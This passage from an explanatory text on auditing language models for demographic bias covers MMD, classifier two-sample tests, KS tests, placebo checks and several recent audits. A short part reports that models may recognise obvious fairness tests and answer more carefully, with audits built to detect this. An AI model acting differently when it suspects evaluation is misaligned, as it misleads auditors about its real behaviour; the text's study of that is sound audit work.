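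The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. One kernel for the job offers scores a pair 1 if both seniority and salary match, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.34 within each group and 0.16 between them, so MMD is 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.32 = 0.36. Another kernel gives one point for matching seniority and one for matching salary. All three averages are then 1, and MMD is 0. An auditor who used the second kernel would miss the difference, as would one who tested the features separately.

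*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to check whether companies that sell access to an open model are running the version its developer released. A company might secretly quantize the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save money, or watermark its output.

To measure power, they made such changes themselves and compared the changed models with the originals. Each trial used 25 prompts, which were short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, and an average of ten continuations per prompt from each model. The continuations were up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Their best kernel compared only continuations of the same prompt and counted the positions where both had the same token. With this kernel, the median power across the changes was 77.4 percent at the 0.05 level, but power was much lower for fp16, a mild form of quantization.

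A kernel that counted only identical answers did worse, because small samples may contain no exact matches. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with another, the test with the best kernel detected every swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75 percent. They then tested 31 commercial services running Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's versions.

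An auditor could use the same design for demographic groups, with matched prompts in place of the Wikipedia extracts. The 77.4 percent figure would not apply, because Gao and colleagues did not test demographic cues. The token-matching kernel compares how often each token appears at each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words combine. An extra word at the start of a reply also shifts every later word, which makes two replies with the same advice look very different. A kernel based on meaning would be more relevant to harm, but the result would depend on how well the kernel captures meaning.

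Even a significant MMD does not show what differs. Lopez-Paz and Oquab criticise kernel tests because their units are hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues partly solved this by comparing distances. They found that one company's version of a Llama model was 0.03 from the original, about as far from it as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. An auditor could similarly compare the distance between two groups with the distance that a harmless change of wording produces.

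### Training a classifier to tell the groups apart

A classifier can search for differences that the auditor has not thought of. If it can guess the group from an output better than chance, the groups' outputs must differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the procedure for two groups of equal size:

1. Label each output with its group.
2. Shuffle the outputs and split them into a training set and a test set.
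3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate how likely an accuracy at least that high would be if every guess had a 50 percent chance of being right.

With 200 test outputs, an accuracy above about 56 percent is significant at the 0.05 level. A classifier that uses one feature and one cut-off can reach an accuracy of at most (1 + D)/2, which is 58 percent for the bell-shaped scores with different spreads. A more flexible classifier can reach 66 percent by assigning scores at both extremes to the group with the wider spread.

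The main drawback is that outputs used to train the classifier can't also be used for testing, so the method is a poor choice for small audits. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident each guess was, which *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists as a cause of low power. An auditor can recover some of that information by using the classifier to score each test output by its probability of belonging to group A, then running a KS test on those scores.

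Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, used classifiers to audit three small open models acting as librarians. Each model answered 2,500 emails to academic libraries and 2,500 to public libraries, signed with names that suggested different sexes and races. The classifiers' only input was how often each answer used the 50 most frequent content words. They trained on four batches of 500 answers and predicted the group for the fifth, rotating until every batch had served as the test set.

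One classifier correctly predicted the person's sex from Llama 3.1's academic answers 55.8 percent of the time. Wang, Clark and Peña examined which words predicted sex and found only one that was both significant and influential. The model began with "Dear" and the person's name in 66.1 percent of replies to women and 48.4 percent of replies to men. This difference is real but probably minor, and a person has to read the classifier's results to judge that.

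They found no significant differences by race in 18 tests, but this is limited evidence of equal treatment because each was a t-test on just five accuracy figures, which gives it little power. The largest result was for the model Ministral in public libraries, with an accuracy of 19.8 percent, compared with 16.7 percent from guessing among six groups. With 2,500 predictions, that is about four standard errors above chance. A binomial test, as in step 5 but with a one-in-six chance, would give a p-value of about 0.00003, far below their corrected threshold of 0.0056. This p-value is approximate because the training sets overlapped, so a permutation test would be a better check.

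Even a significant result may have no clear explanation. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of six models, found that a classifier could guess race from Llama 3.1's answers slightly better than chance, with 18.6 percent accuracy. No individual word was significant, so readers can't tell whether the difference was harmful. A classifier may also perform at chance level because it lacks the right information, and the ones in this audit could not check whether an answer was correct or helpful.

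### Choosing a test

The best test depends on the question, and the auditor should choose it before seeing the results.

| Question | Suitable test | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Does one group get higher values on average? | Welch's t-test | Difference in the feature's own units |
| Does one group tend to get higher ratings? | Mann–Whitney | Share of pairs in which it scores higher |
| Do the groups get different categories of answer? | Chi-square | Percentage in each category |
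| Is a specific harm more common for one group? | Two-proportion test | Both rates |
| Are one group's outcomes less predictable? | Test of spread | Both standard deviations |
| Do the distributions differ, perhaps at the extremes? | Anderson–Darling | A plot of both curves |
| How far apart are the values? | Wasserstein distance with a permutation test | Distance in the feature's own units |
| Could any single cut-off treat the groups differently? | KS | D, its direction and where it occurs |
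| Do the texts differ in some unknown way? | Classifier or MMD | Words or examples that explain the difference |

For a single numerical feature, the KS test is the right choice when the auditor doesn't know which cut-off users will apply and wants to limit the worst gap in pass rates. For example, a company might sell a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and let each employer choose its own pass mark. If every employer had to use a pass mark of 70, a two-proportion test at that mark would usually be more powerful.

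If the auditor only wants to detect a difference and doesn't need the value of D, Anderson–Darling is usually a better default. For free text, a sensible plan is to test a few features that matter to users, then train a classifier to look for differences those tests missed. The auditor can turn whatever the classifier finds, such as the use of "Dear", into a feature and test it on new outputs.

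## What a difference, or its absence, says about bias

If a KS test rejects the null hypothesis and the auditor can rule out chance, clustered samples and scorer errors as the cause, the model's outputs depend on the group in the prompt. To call this bias, the auditor also has to show that the outputs should not depend on the group.

### Prompts that ask for a difference

Yilmaz and Ashqar asked ChatGPT for slogans "targeting" women, divorced people or people with a PhD. A marketer who writes that prompt wants a slogan that suits the audience. If ChatGPT had written the same slogans for every group, the KS tests would have shown no difference, but the slogans would not have met part of the request.

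A significant result in this audit may therefore show only that ChatGPT followed instructions. The example slogan for single people promises to secure their "solo savings journey", which is roughly what the marketer requested. The one for women begins "Savings made beautiful", which relies on a stereotype the marketer did not request. A KS test can't distinguish between these two kinds of tailoring.

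An auditor can avoid the problem by moving the demographic cue out of the request. For example, a user named Emily or Greg could ask for a slogan aimed at "any individual", so there is no reason to tailor it. The auditor could also keep the audience in the request but test something that shouldn't vary with it, such as the interest rate the model suggests advertising.

### Differences that are correct

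Suppose an auditor asks a model which health checks a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old should have, and counts the checks in each answer. A good model will usually list more for the older person, so D may be close to 1. A D of 0 would suggest that at least one of the two people was getting poor advice.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues argue that research on language models has neglected cases where groups should get different answers. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. An auditor who runs a KS test on matched prompts and treats a D of 0 as the ideal also rewards models for this.

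They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups. One asks which headwear a clothing shop may forbid an interviewee to wear. Under US law, the shop can ban a baseball cap but has to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. They scored models in two ways:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
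- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers, divided by that number plus the number of times the model made a distinction where it should have made none.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions of the first kind correctly and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 0.60, and its second score is 600/800 = 0.75, because 600 of the 800 distinctions it makes are correct. A model that never distinguishes between groups would pass a KS audit, but its difference awareness is 0.

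GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. In some cases, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but denied it after being given that instruction.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models decide whether a situation called for different treatment before answering. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, this method produced the highest difference awareness of the five they compared. But a model can raise that score just by making distinctions more often. Wang and colleagues found that prompts encouraging distinctions improved difference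 awareness but worsened contextual awareness.

There is still a good case for equal treatment as the default. A person's group is irrelevant to most decisions. An employer comparing two identical résumés, for example, has no good reason to offer different salaries. Equal treatment protects people from arbitrary discrimination, is easy to check, and doesn't depend on the model's judgement about which differences matter. A model allowed to treat groups differently may do so where it shouldn't, and even an accurate generalisation about a group can be wrong for the person asking.

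The harder disagreements are about values. The new benchmark counts it as correct to favour greater efforts to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, which many people would dispute. Wang and colleagues separate such questions from factual ones and accept that users may reject the values behind them.

Auditors can avoid most of these disputes by asking only questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, as Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) did in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. Their salary prompts, for instance, give the job, location, education and experience. An auditor who finds a difference on such a prompt has a much stronger case for calling it bias.

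When the right answer depends on the group, the auditor can change the feature. Instead of counting the health checks that the model recommended, the scorer could use a medical guideline to identify the checks appropriate for a patient of that age and sex, then record the share of them that the model recommended. Both groups should then have the same distribution, so the KS test is useful again.

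### Who gains and who loses

An auditor can know which group has the higher values without knowing which group is better off. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, had 11 models assign priorities to emergency calls, from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). When someone was being followed home, the models gave the call a higher average priority if the victim was a woman. When a man left a bag in a subway station, they gave the call a higher average priority if the caller's description suggested that he was Muslim. These two differences could have the same D, but the first gets help to a woman sooner, while the second sends police after a man sooner because of his apparent religion.

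Auditors sometimes have no agreed standard for a good outcome. In the pain-treatment audit by Young and Matthews, the White male reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of answers from one model configuration and 93 percent from another. If a model gives one group of patients more opioids, the auditor needs to know what dose they should have received before deciding whether the difference helps or harms them.

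In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) define bias in terms of the group that loses out. They ask whether a demographic cue changes a candidate's score or rank, whether that changes who makes the shortlist, and whether the changes mainly hurt particular groups. A KS test on the scores addresses only the first of these questions.

A model can also treat two groups equally but badly. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse a man, or a woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They put each question to each model 50 times, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 every time to both questions, while Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1. D is 0 for all three models,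 even though DeepSeek's answers are at the opposite end of the scale from the other two.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered 7 about a man but averaged 1.48 about a woman. With that average, at most 8 percent of the answers about a woman can have been 7, so the KS statistic D is at least 0.92. The KS test would detect this difference easily, but it can't show which answers were acceptable.

### Opposite differences that cancel out

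A pooled test can also find no difference when a model treats the groups differently on every prompt. Suppose an auditor scores the warmth of a model's replies to 20 prompts:

| Prompts | Men's replies | Women's replies |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Other 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| All 20 pooled | Half 0.3, half 0.7 | Half 0.3, half 0.7 |

The pooled distributions are identical, so D is 0, but within each prompt D is 1 because every reply to one gender is warmer than every reply to the other.

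A model can be unfair even when differences between groups balance out across prompts. For example, it might discourage men from nursing in some prompts and women from engineering in others.

Pairing the replies by prompt reveals the problem only if the auditor looks beyond the average. The differences are +0.4 for half the prompts and −0.4 for the rest, so a paired test of the average difference would also find nothing. The auditor needs several replies per gender to each prompt, and can then test all the prompts together:

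1. Calculate D separately for each prompt, and average the results.
2. Shuffle the gender labels among the replies to each prompt, without moving replies between prompts.
3. Recalculate the average D, and repeat the shuffle many times to get a p-value, as in the earlier permutation tests.

With five replies per gender and no ties, D for a single prompt averages 0.46 even if the model treats men and women alike. An average of 1 over 20 prompts would therefore be overwhelming evidence of a difference. If there is only one name per gender, those particular names may still be causing the difference.

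Guey and colleagues found that, in Mandarin, cues that a person was Muslim raised the average priority of the call about an abandoned bag by 0.227 levels but lowered that of the call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.261. These changes nearly cancel, so the average change across the two calls is −0.017.

They report p-values below 0.001 for both effects, but these are probably too small. They ran each of ten wordings three times at temperature 0, so many answers were near-duplicates. Agreement between models is better evidence for the first effect, since eight of the 11 raised the priority of the abandoned-bag call and only one lowered it. A few models produced most of the second effect.

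Differences can also cancel when an auditor pools several models. Bolzoni and Capraro gave ten models short phrases in the style of a child, such as one about a favourite doll, and asked each model to imagine the writer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers went against the stereotype for 31 percent of the feminine phrases and 1 percent of the masculine ones. Mistral Small 4 showed the opposite pattern, at 16 and 39 percent. Averaged over all ten models, the figures are 17 and 13 percent, which hides how much the models differ.

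An auditor can report two averages to show whether differences in opposite directions are cancelling out. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) had models write about people in 40 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted the share of texts about women from the share about men. Their "skew" measure averages these differences, keeping their signs, while "neutrality" averages their absolute values. If a model makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, skew across the two jobs is 0 and neutrality is 1, which is as far from parity as possible.

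Chance inflates the second measure, neutrality, just as it inflates D. With 30 texts per occupation, neutrality would average about 0.15 even if a coin toss decided the gender in each text.

### A large audit that found no reliable difference

The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran shows how much work it takes to make a null result informative. They wanted to check a finding from a study of how models distribute charitable aid. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

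Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. For each domain, they combined 12 applications or patient files with 40 names. The models rated each combination from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed.

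Comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's, in three domains and three formats gave the 36 planned comparisons. None was significant after correction. These are the results for Black and White names in hiring, where positive figures favour Black applicants:

| Format | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
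| Interview decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking among four | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |

The interview result is the most reassuring, because it corresponds to a D of only about 0.002.

The ranking test used four kinds of sets, with 150 of each per domain:

| Kind of set | How the four candidates differ |
|---|---|
| Transparent | Only in the race that the name suggests |
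| Irrelevant detail | Only in a hobby or neighbourhood |
| Disguised | In race and in the quality of the application |
| Placebo | In quality, with all the names from one race and gender |

Models gave all four candidates the same rank in every transparent set. Similarly, in *FairFund-Bench*, most models split $10,000 equally when race or gender was the obvious difference between claimants. The gaps between groups there were three to four times larger when the comparison was disguised. One explanation is that models recognise an obvious bias test and respond more carefully.

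Vohra and Ravikiran found that this explanation is hard to test. Their models also tied every set in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked what the request was for, the models described 89 percent of both kinds of set as fairness or bias tests. A model may tie identical applications because it detects signs of a test or simply because they are equally good.

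How the researchers asked about the purpose also mattered. When models chose from a list of possible purposes, they picked a fairness test for 70 percent of the disguised sets and 74 percent of the placebo sets, which contained no demographic contrast. When they had to answer in their own words, the rates were 2 and 5 percent. Without the placebo sets, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of the list for models recognizing the fairness test.

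Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data are not enough to establish which effect is really larger. Each race appeared equally often in each place in the list, so the advantage of being listed first could not be mistaken for racial bias.

### Could the audit have found a difference?

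To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps of known size to the emergency rankings and ran their analysis again:

| Planted gap | Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted gaps, but the analysis reliably detected only the two larger ones. The largest ranking penalty in the charity study was 0.067 positions, so these results alone can't rule out a penalty of that size.

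Equivalence tests gave stronger evidence about hiring. Using the charity study's effects as margins, they ruled out a rating advantage for Black applicants as large as 0.090 points. There were too few original rankings to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected 3,000 more sets of four. The combined data ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions.

They also reran the original charity materials on their five models. Both estimates were in the same direction as the published effects, but both confidence intervals included zero. This is weak evidence that the reversal depends on something in those materials.

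### Checks that a KS audit can copy

Vohra and Ravikiran used regression instead of KS tests to estimate average differences, controlling for the application, the name and the position in the list. Most of their checks would work as well in a KS audit.

For a placebo comparison, an auditor could split 20 White men's names at random into two sets of ten and run the whole analysis as if the sets were different demographic groups. Over many random splits, about 5 percent of the tests should reject at the 0.05 level. If 30 percent do, the analysis is probably treating outputs for the same name as independent when they aren't. The placebo has to split the data by name, as the real comparison does, because splitting repeated answers for a single name would leave that name's peculiarities in both halves and wouldn't reveal the problem.

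To plant a difference, the auditor adds a known harm to one of the placebo sets, then checks how often the test detects it. Suppose a model's ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and the auditor lowers a random tenth of one set's ratings by one point wherever possible. About 20 percent of applicants are just above each cut-off, and only a tenth of those move below it, so D is about 0.02. With 1,000 ratings per group, a KS test would usually miss this. An auditor who considers that harm serious would need to collect more data or use a paired test.

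If the outputs are texts, it is better to plant the difference in the texts than in the scores, because this checks the scorer as well as the test. For instance, the auditor could delete the salary advice from a tenth of the replies in one set.

A KS audit that shows candidates side by side should also balance their order, so that each group appears equally often in each position. In any audit, the auditor can recalculate D leaving out one name or document at a time, to see whether a single one produces the whole result.

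Checks on subsets of the data need the same care as the main test. The auditor should confirm that both groups have the same documents in every subset, because a mismatch caused the false racial gap when Vohra and Ravikiran tried new wordings.

### What the null result does not exclude

Some of the 36 differences may be real even though none was statistically significant. In lending, the models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than White ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The p-value is about 0.003, which narrowly misses the 0.0014 threshold for the smallest of 36 p-values. The hiring difference was almost the same size. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants in ratings would fit their results.

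The equivalence margins came from the effects found in an earlier study, not from a judgement about harm. A result inside the margin shows that any difference is smaller than the one that study reported, but the difference could still matter to someone close to a cut-off. In lending and emergency medicine, the ranking test was also too imprecise to detect a penalty as small as 0.067 positions.

Because the regressions compared averages, they could have missed a difference in spread, like the one between the earlier sets of salary offers with equal averages. A KS test would be a useful addition. The other 2026 audits in this section also rely mainly on comparisons of averages, ranks or rates, and the KS audits by Yilmaz and Ashqar and by Gerszberg and colleagues tested older models, so there is little published evidence of what KS tests would find in current ones.

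Opposite effects on different applications could also have cancelled out. Leaving out any one of the 12 applications changed the main results by no more than 0.02, but this check can't rule out opposing effects as large as 0.2. If six applications had an effect of +0.2 and six had −0.2, the average would be 0, and leaving one out would change it by only 0.2/11, or about 0.02.

The models also ran with reasoning turned off where possible, on a small set of synthetic applications that anyone can download. The results may not apply to other models, settings or documents.

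One audit can also give strong evidence of equality for one feature and weak evidence for another, even when neither shows a significant difference. Young and Matthews found that every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For opioid decisions, where the result was also non-significant, their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

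### Do test prompts predict behaviour in use?

Lum and colleagues compared the results of a standard bias test with those of three more realistic tasks. The standard test gave a model an unfinished sentence such as "accountant is" and measured how likely the next word was to be male or female. The realistic tasks were writing bedtime stories, descriptions of typical product users, and exercises for people learning English.

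Across three measures of bias and three realistic tasks, the correlation between seven models' bias rankings on the standard test and on the realistic task averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57. Using the standard test to choose the least biased of three Llama 2 models would have given the right answer in three of nine cases, the same as guessing. The realistic tasks did not predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

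This is a good reason to distrust the standard test, but it doesn't prove the test is useless. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models were also old, from 2022 and 2023.

The surname audit by Abdullah X supports the same conclusion with newer models and more comparisons. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, it found a correlation of only 0.07 between how strongly a model associated a surname with high status and how much the surname affected its decisions.

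The size of the measured difference also depends on how clear-cut the test cases are. Guey and colleagues used six emergencies with violence in progress and nine less clear situations, such as an abandoned bag. The average size of the demographic effect was 0.015 priority levels for the clear emergencies and 0.207 for the others. An auditor who used only clear emergencies would have found almost no effect, because nearly every call got the same priority. Test prompts should therefore include borderline cases, where a small influence can change the answer.

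The most direct solution is to build prompts from the task people will use the model for. An employer that plans to screen nurses should test the model on real nursing applications, with its own instructions and settings. Sending each application separately may also make the test harder for the model to recognise. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to describe the purpose of a request in their own words, the models never called a request with only one application a fairness test.

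### What else a name signals

A name can suggest a person's age, religion, nationality or social class as well as race and gender. A rare name might also affect a model's answer, whatever group it suggests. If an auditor compares common White names with rare Black names, D can't show which of these differences the model reacted to.

Abdullah X controlled for rarity by comparing elite Chilean surnames with both common surnames and rare surnames that had no elite label. All eight models associated the elite surnames with high status more strongly than the rare non-elite ones, so rarity alone could not explain the association. An auditor studying race could add rare White names and common Black names, or choose names that suggest different social classes within each race.

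The reason for the difference matters less for some purposes. If a model offers Lakisha a lower salary because it associates her name with poverty, she still loses money, and so will other Black women with similar names. The reason matters when the auditor claims that race itself caused the difference or a developer tries to correct it.

Names can also be too weak a cue. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race with names, stated identities, earlier conversations or dialect. For each prompt, they measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes. The changes depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signalled. Their correlation was about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of cue, but about 0.66 between different types of cue for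 users of the same race.

Dialect and stated identities often produced an average difference between Black and White users, while names and earlier conversations produced little or none. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), which audited 19 models and included dialect, also reported racial stereotypes.

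Dialect is also an imperfect cue for race. Translating "I have had unexplained weight loss" into "I done had unexplained weight loss" changes the wording as well as the speaker's apparent race, and not all Black Americans speak that way. But people write to chatbots in dialect, so a difference in the answers can harm them whichever feature of the text caused it.

Vohra and Ravikiran used only names to signal race and did not measure how strongly each model associated those names with race. Their null result could mean that race did not affect the models' outputs, but it could also be partly because the names did not signal race clearly. An auditor can check this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what it would infer about someone with each name. If the model identifies the intended group, a null result is more informative, although a model may identify race more readily when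 a question draws attention to it than when rating a job application.
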